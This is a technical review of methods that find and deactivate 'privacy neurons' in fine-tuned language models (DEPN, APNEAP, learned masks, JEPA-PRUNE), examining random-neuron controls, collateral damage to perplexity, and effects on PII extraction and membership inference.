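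*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that hard concrete masks looked promising in tests by Chang and colleagues, but that overlap between memorized passages remained a problem.

### A reference model trained without the names

JEPA-PRUNE is for organizations that have fine-tuned a model on their own records, such as legal cases or customer messages, and want to reduce leaks without retraining it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. They train one adapter on the raw records to get the private model, which leaks. A second adapter on the same frozen base gives the public model, which they use only for comparison. Sharing a base makes the two models' internal vectors easier to compare.

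The public model's training text keeps the wording of each record but replaces the PII. Every digit becomes a random digit, and every run of three or more letters becomes a pronounceable invented word, so "Parker" might become "Tavomi" and "4:56 PM" might become "7:31 PM". If an invented word matches real PII in the corpus, the program draws another. The method depends on accurate PII tagging. The synthetic ai4privacy dataset comes with its PII already marked. For the ECHR records and a set of Yelp reviews, Shaaban and Elmahallawy use an automatic tagger, and any name it misses stays in the public model's training text.

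The public model learns to predict this altered text, and it has a further training goal that gives the method its name. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of training in which a model predicts the internal representation of one version of its input from that of another. Here the representation is the model's vector at the last token of the record. From the vector for the record with invented names, a simple linear function has to predict the vector for the same record with a blank marker in place of each name. The full loss is

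L = (ordinary loss on the altered text) + 2 × [1 − cos(predicted vector, actual vector)],

where cos is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Since the two versions differ only in the names, this should lead to representations that depend on the content of the record and very little on who appears in it.

Before looking for neurons, Shaaban and Elmahallawy collect records that the private model has memorized. They remove a person's name from a record and have the model rank 50 candidate names, the true one and 49 from other training records. A record qualifies if the private model ranks the true name first and the original model, before fine-tuning, does not. They take the first 100 qualifying records and keep them separate from the 301 test records.

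This selection partly answers Luo and colleagues' objection that models often guess PII from the prompt. A record doesn't qualify if the original model could work out the name from context. The wrong candidates also come from the training data, so knowing which names occur there isn't enough to pick the right one. The fine-tuned model might still have become better at guessing from context, and a random guess would be right 2% of the time, but most of the qualifying records are probably real cases of memorization.

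### Comparing a record with its placeholder version

For each leaked record, Shaaban and Elmahallawy prepare a version in which a placeholder for the type of information, such as "FIRSTNAME" in brackets, replaces each piece of PII. The public model's vector for this placeholder version is the reference. They then measure how far the private model's vector is from the reference:

distance = 1 − cos(private model's vector, reference vector).

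They measure the distance between the models twice, first giving the private model the real record and then the placeholder version. The second distance captures differences between the models that are unrelated to the names, such as how they represent legal vocabulary.

A neuron's contribution is the amount by which the distance would shrink if the neuron were at zero. To estimate it, they use integrated gradients with 20 steps, scaling all the neurons in an attention or feed-forward block together. This gives two numbers per neuron, C for the real record and C′ for the placeholder version. Subtracting one from the other would favour the few neurons that are extremely active on any text, because even a small relative change in such a neuron is large in absolute terms. They therefore divide by the total:

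S = (C − C′) / (|C| + |C′| + ε).

The score S lies between −1 and 1. The constant ε is the median of |C| + |C′| over all neurons, and it keeps neurons with negligible contributions from getting extreme scores. In the made-up example below, contributions are in thousandths and ε is 0.5.

| Neuron | C, real record | C′, placeholder version | C − C′ | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-responsive | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
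| Generally important | 50 | 46 | 4 | 0.04 |

The PII-responsive neuron loses most of its contribution when placeholders replace the names, and it scores 0.70. The generally important neuron keeps 92% of its contribution and scores close to zero. Subtraction alone would rank the generally important neuron first, because its difference of 4 is larger than the PII-responsive neuron's 3.5.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy discard neurons with a negative C, which bring the private model closer to the reference, and neurons with a negative S. On each record, they flag the remaining neurons whose score is at least 10% of the record's highest score. They then deactivate the k neurons flagged most often across the 100 records. They set k in advance, between 0.8% and 3.2% of all neurons in the main experiments.

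The 10% rule is lenient because S measures selectivity and ignores the size of a neuron's effect. In the example, a neuron with a C of 0.05 and a C′ of zero would score 0.09, above the cutoff of 0.07, even though it has almost no effect. Much of the selection therefore depends on the vote across records, which favours neurons that many records share, as the votes in DEPN and APNEAP do.

The comparison also doesn't separate memorized names from names in general. The placeholder version of a record contains no natural name at all, so a neuron that responds to any first name, memorized or not, could score highly. Replacing the real name with an invented one would be a stricter control, and the method already generates invented names to train the public model. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried a blank marker instead of the typed placeholders, but not invented names.

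Another limitation is that the distance reflects how the private model represents a real name it has just read in the record, whereas in a leak the model has to produce a name that the prompt doesn't contain. The same neurons may well do both, but the score can't establish this. Researchers have to test it by deactivating the neurons and trying to extract the names.

### How the methods compare

The table sets both methods beside DEPN.

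| | DEPN | Learned mask | JEPA-PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores or optimizes | The probability of the secret, for each neuron | A whole set of gates, to make PII unlikely and other text likely with few gates closed | The distance between the private model's vector and the reference, for each neuron |
| What counts as a neuron | A feed-forward activation | A unit in the query, key, value or feed-forward component | A feed-forward activation or one entry of the attention heads' combined output |
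| Data needed | Secrets known to leak, with the surrounding text | A corpus with the PII marked | The fine-tuning records with the PII marked, including about 100 known leaks |
| Comparison text | None | The rest of the corpus | The same record with placeholders |
| Main cost | 20 gradients per layer for each text | Repeated training passes over the corpus | A second round of fine-tuning and about four times as many gradients as DEPN |

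The following estimates of computation are rough. In a model with 32 layers, JEPA-PRUNE covers 64 blocks with 20 steps each, for two versions of the record. If the program scales each block separately, as the formula implies, it computes 2,560 gradients per record, compared with 640 for DEPN. Shaaban and Elmahallawy ran their experiments on H100 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory. Chen and colleagues don't report running times, but mask training has to run the model forwards and backwards on every text in every pass.

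JEPA-PRUNE counts 163,840 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, so its smallest main budget, 0.8%, is 1,311 neurons. DEPN would count fewer in the same model because it leaves out attention neurons.

To test DEPN on the same models, Shaaban and Elmahallawy had to adapt it from BERT to GPT-style models. Their version computes attribution scores for the negative log-likelihood of the PII, which falls as the PII becomes more likely. Neurons that make the PII more likely therefore get negative scores, and the signs would have to be reversed before picking the highest scores. They don't mention doing this. If they didn't, their version deactivated neurons that made the PII less likely, and its results would tell us little about the original method. They also cite LDEDE, a 2026 method by Zhao Zhengyuan and colleagues, under "neuron-mask or polarity-aware editing", which suggests that LDEDE takes into account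 the sign of a neuron's effect.

None of the three methods compares a memorized detail with a similar one that the model hasn't memorized. A neuron that helps produce a real phone number but not an invented one put in its place would be a much better candidate for storing that number than a neuron that helps with both. The mask's second loss mostly protects ordinary words, and JEPA-PRUNE's placeholders remove the format of the information as well as its content. Like DEPN, both methods can therefore select neurons that handle names or numbers in general.

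## Does deactivating the chosen neurons do more than deactivating random ones?

In the three studies that test this, deactivating the chosen neurons nearly always reduces leakage more than deactivating the same number of random neurons. But random deactivation also reduces leakage, often a third to a half as much.

A drop in leakage after deactivation shows that the model was using those neurons to produce the secret, but not that the localization method chose well. The model may use many other neurons for the same secret, and almost any disturbance may make an exact string of digits harder to reproduce. Deactivating the same number of random neurons measures how much of the drop would have happened whichever neurons were chosen. Suppose deactivating 200 chosen neurons lowers the exposure of a phone number from 16 bits to 10. If deactivating 200 random neurons lowers it only to 15.5, the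 choice of neurons accounts for nearly all of the effect. If the random neurons lower it to 10.5, the choice accounts for only 0.5 bits of the 6-bit drop, even though the phone number is now much harder to extract.

One way to summarize the comparison is the random share:

random share = (drop in leakage with random neurons) / (drop in leakage with chosen neurons).

It is 0.5/6, or 8%, in the first case and 5.5/6, or 92%, in the second.

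### What a random control should match

A random control should at least deactivate as many neurons as the method selected, and all three studies do this. It should also match the selected neurons layer by layer, because localization methods often favour some layers over others. Most of the neurons that Wu and colleagues selected are in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, but a random draw would take only about a quarter of its neurons from those layers. Changes there affect the output almost directly, with little opportunity for the model to compensate. A method could therefore beat a control that ignores layers just by favouring the last ones, whichever neurons it picked there. The same problem arises if a method selects from both attention and the feed-forward block and the control doesn't match how many neurons come from each.

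Activation size is harder to match between the chosen and random neurons. Gradient attribution multiplies a neuron's gradients by its normal value, so it tends to select highly active neurons. Many random neurons will be nearly inactive on any given text, and changing a neuron's value from 3 to 0 usually disturbs the model more than changing it from 0.05 to 0. A stricter control would draw random neurons with similar activations, as some researchers do for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions learned by an auxiliary network.

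A more closely matched control is not always better, because different controls test different things. If a model does store phone numbers in its last layers, finding those layers should count partly in a method's favor. It does count when the control matches only the number of neurons, while a layer-matched control tests whether the method also found the right neurons within each layer.

The random draw also needs repeating, because a single draw may happen to include a few neurons that the whole model depends on, or none. If a researcher draws 19 random sets and the chosen set is no better than a random one, the chosen set has only a 1 in 20 chance of reducing leakage more than all 19.

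Finally, as with learned masks, the test should use secrets that weren't used to choose the neurons. In their APNEAP experiments, Wu and colleagues used 22 leaked phone numbers to locate neurons in GPT-2, and deactivating those neurons lowered the exposure of the same 22 numbers by 9.9 bits. Judging from their averages, the exposure of the other 71 memorized numbers fell by only about 2.5 bits, or about 5 if a higher starting value in one of their tables is correct. Part of the difference arises because they had picked the 22 numbers for their high exposure, which left more room for it to fall.

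The three studies meet these requirements to different degrees.

| | DEPN | Dong and colleagues | JEPA-PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same layers | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Same component | Presumably (feed-forward only) | Presumably (feed-forward only) | Yes |
| Similar activation size | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Random draws | Not stated | Not stated | One |
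| Separate test items | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

### Controls that match only the number of neurons

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing neurons in their Enron-trained BERT-base: their own attribution score, Dai and colleagues' single-token score for knowledge neurons, and random choice. Before deactivation, the phone numbers had an average exposure of 15.54 bits.

| Choice of neurons | Exposure afterwards | Drop in bits | Rank multiplied by |
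|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN | 9.78 | 5.76 | 54 |
| Knowledge-neuron score | 10.75 | 4.79 | 28 |
| Random | 12.48 | 3.06 | 8 |

Deactivating random neurons lowered exposure by 3.06 bits, which is 53% of the 5.76-bit drop from deactivating the chosen ones. The share would be 55% using the slightly higher starting exposure of 15.74 bits given in the main results. The gap looks much wider in terms of ranks. A phone number that the model ranked first would fall to about 54th place with the chosen neurons deactivated and to about 8th with the random ones deactivated.

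The comparison suggests that targeting helps, but it used 20 phone numbers and, as far as Wu and colleagues report, one random draw. Their claim that it shows "unequivocally" that their method works is therefore too strong. The comparison is weaker evidence for the value of their own score, since the knowledge-neuron score achieved 83% of the same drop.

They also ran the random control only for this small set of strongly memorized numbers. When they tried to protect 1,000 phone numbers by deactivating 2,000 chosen neurons, average exposure fell from 8.32 to 8.03 bits. This 0.29-bit drop is small for so many neurons, so deactivating random ones might have worked equally well. They ran no random control for names. The name scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because they exceed the possible maximum of 1. An appendix also counts a name as memorized if its score is below 1.5, although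 a higher score should mean stronger memorization.

Dong and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned three multilingual models on 4,434 short English texts about people, each with a name, job, phone number and email address. Then they asked the models for these details in English, Chinese, Spanish, German, Japanese and French. They deactivated 500, 1,000 or 2,000 privacy neurons, or the same number of random ones, and measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the correct answer. The scores stay within MRR's valid range of 0 to 1. The table shows the drop in MRR averaged over the six languages, from starting scores of about 0.6.

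| Model | Neurons | Drop in MRR, chosen | Drop in MRR, random | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 14% |
| | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 26% |
| | 2,000 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 23% |
| | 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.014 | 21% |
| | 2,000 | 0.133 | 0.047 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 500 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 47% |
| | 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.028 | 47% |
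| | 2,000 | 0.087 | 0.049 | 56% |

Deactivating the chosen neurons reduced leakage more than deactivating random ones in 52 of the 54 comparisons (three models, six languages and three set sizes). The result is consistent, though the languages aren't independent tests. One exception, German in Llama 3.2 3B, is tiny. The other is Japanese in Qwen2.5-7B, where deactivating 2,000 chosen neurons lowered the MRR from 0.607 to 0.583, while deactivating 2,000 random ones lowered it to 0.562. This exception is doubtful, because the main results give a score of 0.43 for the same model and language after deactivating the privacy neurons. Either the two experiments differed or one of the numbers is wrong.

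In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the advantage comes from the first 500 neurons. Increasing the number of deactivated neurons from 1,000 to 2,000 lowered the MRR by a further 0.015 for chosen neurons and 0.020 for random ones, so the extra chosen neurons had no more effect than random ones. The other two models may also have had too few privacy neurons for the largest test, which deactivated 2,000. Dong and colleagues report that their method selected between 1,864 and 1,937 neurons per language in Qwen2.5-7B and between 1,715 and 1,763 in Llama 3.2 3B. They don't explain how they reached 2,000, though they may have relaxed the thresholds or added neurons selected for other languages.

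The main weakness of this control is that the random neurons weren't matched to the privacy neurons by layer, and the privacy neurons cluster in the final layers. Dong and colleagues also used the logit lens, a technique that converts the vector at each layer into a prediction as if it were the final one. In the intact Qwen2.5-7B, the MRR after layer 27 of 28 was 0.17. It fell to 0.04 both when they deactivated random neurons and when they deactivated the privacy neurons shared by all six languages. After the last layer, the MRR recovered to 0.61 with random neurons deactivated, close to the original 0.63, but only to 0.47 with the privacy neurons deactivated. The last layer compensated for most of the disruption from the random neurons, so deactivating the privacy neurons may have a larger effect partly because they are in layers where the model can no longer compensate. Measuring how much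 their location contributes would require deactivating random neurons from the same layers.

### A control that also matches layers and components

Shaaban and Elmahallawy provide such a control for JEPA-PRUNE. Their random set has as many neurons in each layer as the chosen set, split the same way between attention and the feed-forward block. They test on the 301 records they held out when choosing the neurons. Inference accuracy is the share of these records for which the model ranks the true name first among 50 candidates. These are the results on the synthetic ai4privacy dataset.

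| Model | Neurons deactivated | Accuracy, chosen | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (40.86% before) | 0.8% | 9.30% | 31.23% |
| | 1.6% | 8.64% | 21.59% |
| | 3.2% | 4.98% | 14.95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (17.28% before) | 0.8% | 7.31% | 14.62% |
| | 1.6% | 5.32% | 9.63% |
| | 3.2% | 2.66% | 8.64% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (11.96% before) | 0.8% | 5.98% | 10.30% |
| | 1.6% | 4.65% | 5.98% |
| | 3.2% | 2.99% | 3.65% |

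The result for Gemma-2-2B is the strongest evidence so far that the choice of neurons matters. Deactivating the chosen 0.8% of neurons reduced accuracy more than deactivating a random 3.2%. Differences between layers can't explain this, because the random neurons were matched to the chosen ones by layer. Mistral-7B shows a similar gap. Deactivating 1.6% of its neurons lowered accuracy from 49.17% to 6.64% for the chosen set and to 29.57% for the random set.

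For Llama 3.2 1B, deactivating random neurons worked almost as well as deactivating the chosen ones at the larger set sizes. With 1.6% of neurons deactivated, the model still identified the true name in 14 of the 301 records after targeted deactivation and in 18 after random deactivation. With 3.2%, the counts were 9 and 11. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But a separate experiment on the same model and dataset suggests that the method had found some important neurons. Deactivating only the top 125, or 0.08% of the total, lowered accuracy to 6.98%, whereas deactivating 1,311 random neurons left it at 10.30%. Most of the effect seems to come from the first hundred or so chosen neurons, after which a growing random set can catch up. Similar results at large set sizes are therefore compatible with a small core of neurons that matter much more than the others.

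Across five models and up to three datasets, deactivating the chosen neurons lowered accuracy more than deactivating random ones in all 31 comparisons, but these differences don't all deserve the same weight. On Yelp reviews, deactivating the chosen 0.8% of Llama 3.2 1B's neurons lowered accuracy from 35.22% to 3.99%, compared with 31.89% for random neurons. However, deactivating the chosen neurons also multiplied perplexity on unseen reviews by 55, and a model that can no longer predict ordinary text can't rank names well either. On the court records, the same model scored 23.59% with the chosen 0.8% deactivated and 24.92% with the same number of random neurons deactivated, so the method had almost no advantage.

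The results also show why one random draw is not enough. In Llama 3.2 3B, deactivating 0.8% of the neurons at random lowered accuracy on the court records from 42.19% to 34.88%, yet deactivating 1.6% lowered it only to 35.88%. On Yelp reviews, random deactivation of 0.8% raised accuracy slightly. Accuracy probably varies by at least a few percentage points from one random draw to another. That is too little to explain the 22-point gap for Gemma-2-2B, but it may explain the smaller gaps.

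Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tested whether an attacker could get names out of the model without knowing anything about the records. They had Gemma-2-2B generate 10,240 texts without a prompt and counted the distinct names in them that appeared in the training records but not in texts from the original model. The intact model produced 474 such names. After they deactivated 1.6% of the neurons, the count was 59 with the chosen set and 489 with the random set. For the court records, the count fell from 126 to 9 with the chosen set and to 80 with the random set.

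They conclude that the chosen neurons carry the memorized names themselves, but their precision figures suggest a less specific explanation. Precision is the share of names in the generated texts that come from the training records. On ai4privacy it hardly changed, going from 8.04% in the intact model to 8.74% with the chosen neurons deactivated. Dividing the counts of memorized names by these percentages implies that the intact model generated about 5,900 different names and the edited model about 700, so invented names fell by about the same proportion as memorized ones. The chosen neurons clearly matter far more than random ones for producing names, but this experiment doesn't show that they matter more for memorized names than for others.

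In a third attack, called membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. With a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 44.7% of Gemma-2-2B's training records. Deactivating the chosen 0.8% of neurons lowered this to 11.0%, while deactivating a random 0.8% lowered it to 31.6%. The random set's reduction was about 40% as large as the chosen set's.

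### Studies without random neurons

Chen and colleagues don't include a control that deactivates random neurons. They compare their learned mask with removing PII from the training data, adding noise when the model generates text, and further training to make the model forget. The "RANDOM" category in one of their figures refers to random information in the corpus, for which they learned a separate mask, not to random neurons.

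In GPT-Neo-1.3B trained on the court records, deactivating the chosen neurons lowered memorization accuracy from 63.3% to 20.0% for personal details, but only from 80.0% to 74.7% for other information. This suggests that the effect is selective, which it probably wouldn't be with random neurons. However, the mask used to choose the neurons was trained to produce this difference. Deactivating random neurons with the same distribution over layers and components would show how much of the 43-point drop for personal details depends on which neurons are chosen.

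The main APNEAP experiments don't answer the question either. Wu and colleagues compare APNEAP with DEPN, with training that adds noise to protect privacy, and with retraining on data without private details. APNEAP shifts the activations of privacy neurons by a steering vector instead of setting them to zero. The vector is the average difference between activations on texts with real private details and activations on the same texts with harmless substitutes.

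In 2025, djdumpling and two classmates at Yale replicated APNEAP for a course and added a control with random noise. They selected 759 neurons in GPT-Neo-1.3B and tested about 200 leaked email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron corpus. Shifting the neurons by the steering vector lowered the MRR by 43.2% and exposure by 30.6%. Adding random noise to the same neurons lowered the MRR by 42.9% and exposure by 43.6%, and raised perplexity slightly more.

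djdumpling concludes that "identifying privacy neurons is more critical than the specific steering direction". The experiment supports only half of this. It shows that the direction of the shift made little difference, but the students never applied the noise to randomly chosen neurons, so they can't tell whether identifying privacy neurons mattered. If noise in 759 other neurons had worked equally well, the selection would have been as unnecessary as the steering vector. This is a real possibility because 652 of the 759 neurons were in layers 2 to 4 of 24, and a disturbance that early affects everything the model computes afterwards. A fair control would add the same amount of noise to random neurons in those layers.

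### Why random deactivation reduces leakage

The answer depends partly on how researchers choose their test items. Wu and colleagues kept only phone numbers with an exposure above 15 bits, and Dong and colleagues focused on the 3% of items that leaked most. These items rank near the top, where almost any change lowers their rank. If the true phone number ranks 16th among a million candidates, only 15 candidates can drop below it, while nearly a million can move above it. A disturbance that shifts all the candidates' probabilities at random will therefore tend to push the true number down, even if it has nothing to do with memory.

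Random deactivation also seems to damage memorized text more than other text. Shaaban and Elmahallawy found that it raised perplexity more on training records than on new records of the same kind in all five of their models. In Gemma-2-2B, deactivating 3.2% of the neurons at random raised perplexity by 78% on the ai4privacy training records but by only 10% on unseen ones. This is probably because a model can predict ordinary words from many overlapping cues, such as grammar and topic, so losing a few neurons matters little. Those cues don't help it predict an arbitrary name or number, and reproducing one may depend on many small contributions adding up correctly.

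This may be why random deactivation harms ranking more than it harms free generation. In Gemma-2-2B, deactivating 1.6% of the neurons at random nearly halved the model's accuracy at picking the right name for a record, but the model still generated as many training names as before.

The random set may also happen to contain privacy neurons, but for DEPN this can't explain much if privacy neurons are few. A random set of 200 out of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons would include, on average, only about one of the 200 that Wu and colleagues selected. Deactivating that one neuron should not produce 53% of the effect of deactivating all 200. Either many neurons outside the selected set also help to store the phone numbers, or deactivating random neurons disturbs the model in general. The disturbance would have to be subtle, because perplexity on other Enron emails stayed at 3.07 after random deactivation.

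If thousands of neurons each hold a small part of a phone number, the selected neurons are only the most important of them. If instead any exact string is easily disturbed, deactivating a large random share of neurons reveals little about where the number is stored. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing random deactivation on a phone number that the model did not see in training but can copy from earlier in the prompt. Copying also requires every digit to be right, but it doesn't rely on memory of the training data. If random deactivation damaged copying as much as recall, general fragility would be the better explanation.

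## What else does deactivating privacy neurons damage?

Leakage also falls when a model gets worse at everything. Setting all of a model's neurons to zero would stop it from revealing phone numbers, but it wouldn't show that they are all privacy neurons. In the test where a model ranks 50 candidate names, guessing is 2% accurate, so a score near 2% after an edit could mean that the model has lost the memorized names or that it can no longer process text at all. Researchers need to measure general ability as well as leakage before they can call a set of neurons specific to private information. The damage they report ranges from almost none to complete collapse, even for the same method on the same model.

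### Comparing edits that do equal damage

The random controls discussed so far deactivate as many neurons as the method selected. But a researcher could deactivate more random neurons if a small set did little harm, so it also matters how far leakage falls for a given amount of damage. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's results for Llama 3.2 1B on the ai4privacy records allow this comparison. Perplexity here is measured on unseen records, relative to the intact model.

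| Neurons deactivated | Accuracy at picking the true name | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.96% | 1.00 |
| Chosen, 0.08% | 6.98% | 1.01 |
| Random, 0.8% | 10.30% | 1.04 |
| Chosen, 0.8% | 5.98% | 1.15 |
| Random, 1.6% | 5.98% | 1.11 |
| Chosen, 1.6% | 4.65% | 1.79 |
| Random, 3.2% | 3.65% | 1.48 |

Deactivating a random 1.6% of neurons gave the same accuracy as deactivating the chosen 0.8%, with slightly less damage. Deactivating a random 3.2% lowered accuracy more than deactivating the chosen 1.6% and did less damage. In this model, only the smallest chosen set has a clear advantage over random neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the chosen sets have an advantage at every size. Deactivating the chosen 0.8% lowered accuracy more than deactivating a random 3.2%. It also lowered perplexity, while deactivating the random 3.2% raised it by 10%.

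Perplexity can also understate damage because it averages over all tokens. In DEPN's main experiment, perplexity rose from 3.07 to 3.11, or 1.3%. The same rise would occur if one token in every 100 became about 3.6 times less likely and the rest stayed the same. If the deactivated neurons help the model write numbers of any kind, the model could lose much of that ability with little effect on perplexity.

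### Conflicting results for DEPN

On the held-out Enron emails that Wu and colleagues used, perplexity rose from 2.93 to 2.98 for a larger BERT, about as small an increase as for BERT-base. Deactivating 100 neurons in a smaller BERT raised its perplexity more, from 4.09 to 4.57. The damage also grew with the number of phone numbers to protect. Deactivating 2,000 neurons to protect 1,000 phone numbers raised BERT-base's perplexity by 24% and gave very little protection.

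Their test on 100 randomly chosen training sentences is better evidence of specificity. DEPN raised perplexity on these sentences by 60%, from 2.30 to 3.67, compared with 1.3% on held-out emails, so the edit affected the targeted sentences more than other office correspondence. Some of this gap may arise because memorized text is generally fragile, and Wu and colleagues report no random control for these sentences that could test this.

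Later studies of DEPN on GPT-style models got very different results. Dong and colleagues found modest damage, while Shaaban and Elmahallawy found that their adaptation of DEPN ruined every model they tried. The ranges in the table cover different datasets.

| Model | Study | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dong and colleagues | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dong and colleagues | 1.08 |
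| Llama 3.2 3B | Shaaban and Elmahallawy | 46 to 144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dong and colleagues | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shaaban and Elmahallawy | 1,474 to 2,560 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Shaaban and Elmahallawy | 756 to 2,033 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shaaban and Elmahallawy | 28 to 258 |
| Mistral-7B | Shaaban and Elmahallawy | 26 to 145 |

In Llama 3.2 3B, the collapse followed the deactivation of only 0.01% to 0.02% of the neurons (a few dozen). In Llama 3.2 1B, deactivating 0.03% was enough on the Yelp reviews. The low leakage after these edits does not show that they removed only the targeted information. On Llama 3.2 1B, the adapted DEPN deactivated neurons located using people's names, but accuracy on the names of organizations also fell, from 33.89% to 1.33%.

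Architecture alone can't explain the disagreement, because two of the models appear in both studies. Shaaban and Elmahallawy compressed their base models to 4-bit weights, but this doesn't seem to have made the models fragile, since deactivating about 5,000 random neurons in Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity by at most 18%.

The number of selected neurons is more informative. Both studies used a 10% threshold, but in Llama 3.2 3B, Dong and colleagues selected 1,763 neurons for English, while Shaaban and Elmahallawy selected only a few dozen. So few neurons can pass this threshold only if a handful of scores are far higher than the rest.

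Language models contain a few units with outsized effects. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that extremely large internal values tend to occur at the first token of a text. The original DEPN scored neurons only at the blanks where the private detail belonged. Shaaban and Elmahallawy scored them at every position, including the first token, so their version may have picked neurons that the whole model depends on. This is an inference that neither study tested, but it could be tested by rerunning the experiment and leaving the few highest-scoring neurons active.

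Other differences in implementation may have contributed. If Shaaban and Elmahallawy didn't reverse the sign of their scores, they selected the wrong neurons. Dong and colleagues may have deactivated a different kind of unit. They report that privacy neurons make up 2.7% to 4.5% of all neurons, but the counts they list are at most 1.4% of the feed-forward activations in any of their models. The same counts would be 3.0% to 3.8% of the entries in the feed-forward blocks' output vectors, which fits the reported range better.

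Shaaban and Elmahallawy's version of DEPN raises perplexity at least 26-fold. They attribute this to privacy-neuron editing in general, but the result holds only for their version. Their experiment does show that a gradient score can select neurons the model needs for all text.

### The cost of learned masks and JEPA-PRUNE

Chen and colleagues report how well their models still recall general information, meaning random training text other than PII, after the neurons in their learned mask are deactivated. The table gives memorization accuracy before and after deactivation.

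| Training text | Model | PII | General information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | GPT-Neo 125M | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
| ECHR | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |
| Enron | GPT-Neo 125M | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| Enron | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |

PII recall fell much more than general recall in three of the four cases. The exception was the small model on the court records, which lost 14 percentage points on PII and 9 on general information. The small model on Enron also had a lower extraction likelihood for general information in free generation, down from 3.21% to 2.00%.

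When Chen and colleagues relaxed the penalty on closed gates, PII recall fell close to zero once the mask covered about 3.5% of neurons, but general recall began to decline at 2%. Removing the last of the PII therefore seems to require deactivating neurons that also support other text. These figures concern recall of the training corpus, so they don't show how well the model handles new text. A developer who wants the model to memorize less might welcome some of the loss.

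Shaaban and Elmahallawy do test unseen text. The table gives the factor by which JEPA-PRUNE multiplied perplexity when they deactivated 0.8%, 1.6% and 3.2% of neurons. The random control never multiplied perplexity by more than 1.48.

| Model | ai4privacy | ECHR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.81, 0.86, 1.04 | 1.06, 1.16, 1.36 | 1.03, 1.11, 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.17, 1.45, 3.20 | 1.05, 1.16, 4.05 | 1.93, 3.09, 8.24 |
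| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.15, 1.79, 5.44 | 1.13, 5.16, 27.4 | 55.3, 12.5, 46.9 |

The two larger models did better. At 1.6%, the factor for Mistral-7B was 0.89 on ai4privacy and 0.99 on ECHR, and the factor for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.15 on ai4privacy and 1.11 on ECHR.

A factor below 1 means that the edited model predicts new records better than the intact one, probably because ten epochs of fine-tuning had overfitted the intact model to its training records. Deactivating 0.8% of Gemma-2-2B's neurons raised perplexity on those records by 64% and lowered it by 19% on unseen ones, which is strong evidence that the chosen neurons were used specifically for memorized text. But the gain from undoing overfitting could hide some real damage, which testing on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning records would help to reveal.

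The small Llama model shows the opposite pattern. On Yelp reviews, its perplexity rose 54.8-fold on tokens outside the PII and 55.3-fold overall, so the edit damaged ordinary words just as badly. Deactivating twice as many neurons reduced the increase to 12.5-fold. The first set probably contained a few neurons essential to the model, whose loss the later deactivations partly offset.

A related privacy risk, membership inference, seems to involve the same kind of entanglement. Fang and Kim (2026), in *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability Are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, found that very few weights make a model vulnerable to it, but that these weights also help the model generalize. They therefore rewind and fine-tune the weights instead of discarding them.

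### The privacy seesaw

Perplexity also doesn't measure whether protecting one person exposes another. Wu and colleagues call this effect the privacy seesaw in their APNEAP paper. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails for ten epochs and used DEPN to protect 22 phone numbers with an exposure above 20 bits. Then they checked all 27,450 phone numbers in the dataset.

| Phone numbers | Average exposure | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
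|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 used to find the neurons | 22.36 → 12.47 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| All 93 memorized | 16.13 → 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| 27,357 not memorized | 8.62 → 8.28 | 22,901 | 977 | 3,479 |

In the text of the paper, Wu and colleagues report that exposure rose for three of the memorized numbers, not six. The starting average of 16.13 bits is probably also wrong. If it were right, the 71 memorized numbers outside the group of 22 would average 14.2 bits, below the 15 bits required for a number to count as memorized. Another table in the paper gives 18.13 bits, which is possible.

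Deactivating a neuron could plausibly protect one person's phone number while exposing another's, because exposure depends on rank. Suppose a neuron promotes the Houston area code 713 after "call me at". Deactivating it makes 713 numbers less likely, so someone's 212 number moves up the ranking even though the model has learned nothing new about that person.

It is unclear how much harm this does. Wu and colleagues count any increase in exposure, however small, and don't report whether any of the 977 numbers became easy to extract. They also don't compare the result with deactivating the same number of random neurons. That might produce as many increases, because almost any change to a model will make some numbers more exposed and others less. A more informative result is that 84% of the numbers that weren't memorized also became less exposed. Neurons chosen for 22 people affected the numbers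 of thousands of others, which suggests that many of these neurons handle phone numbers in general.

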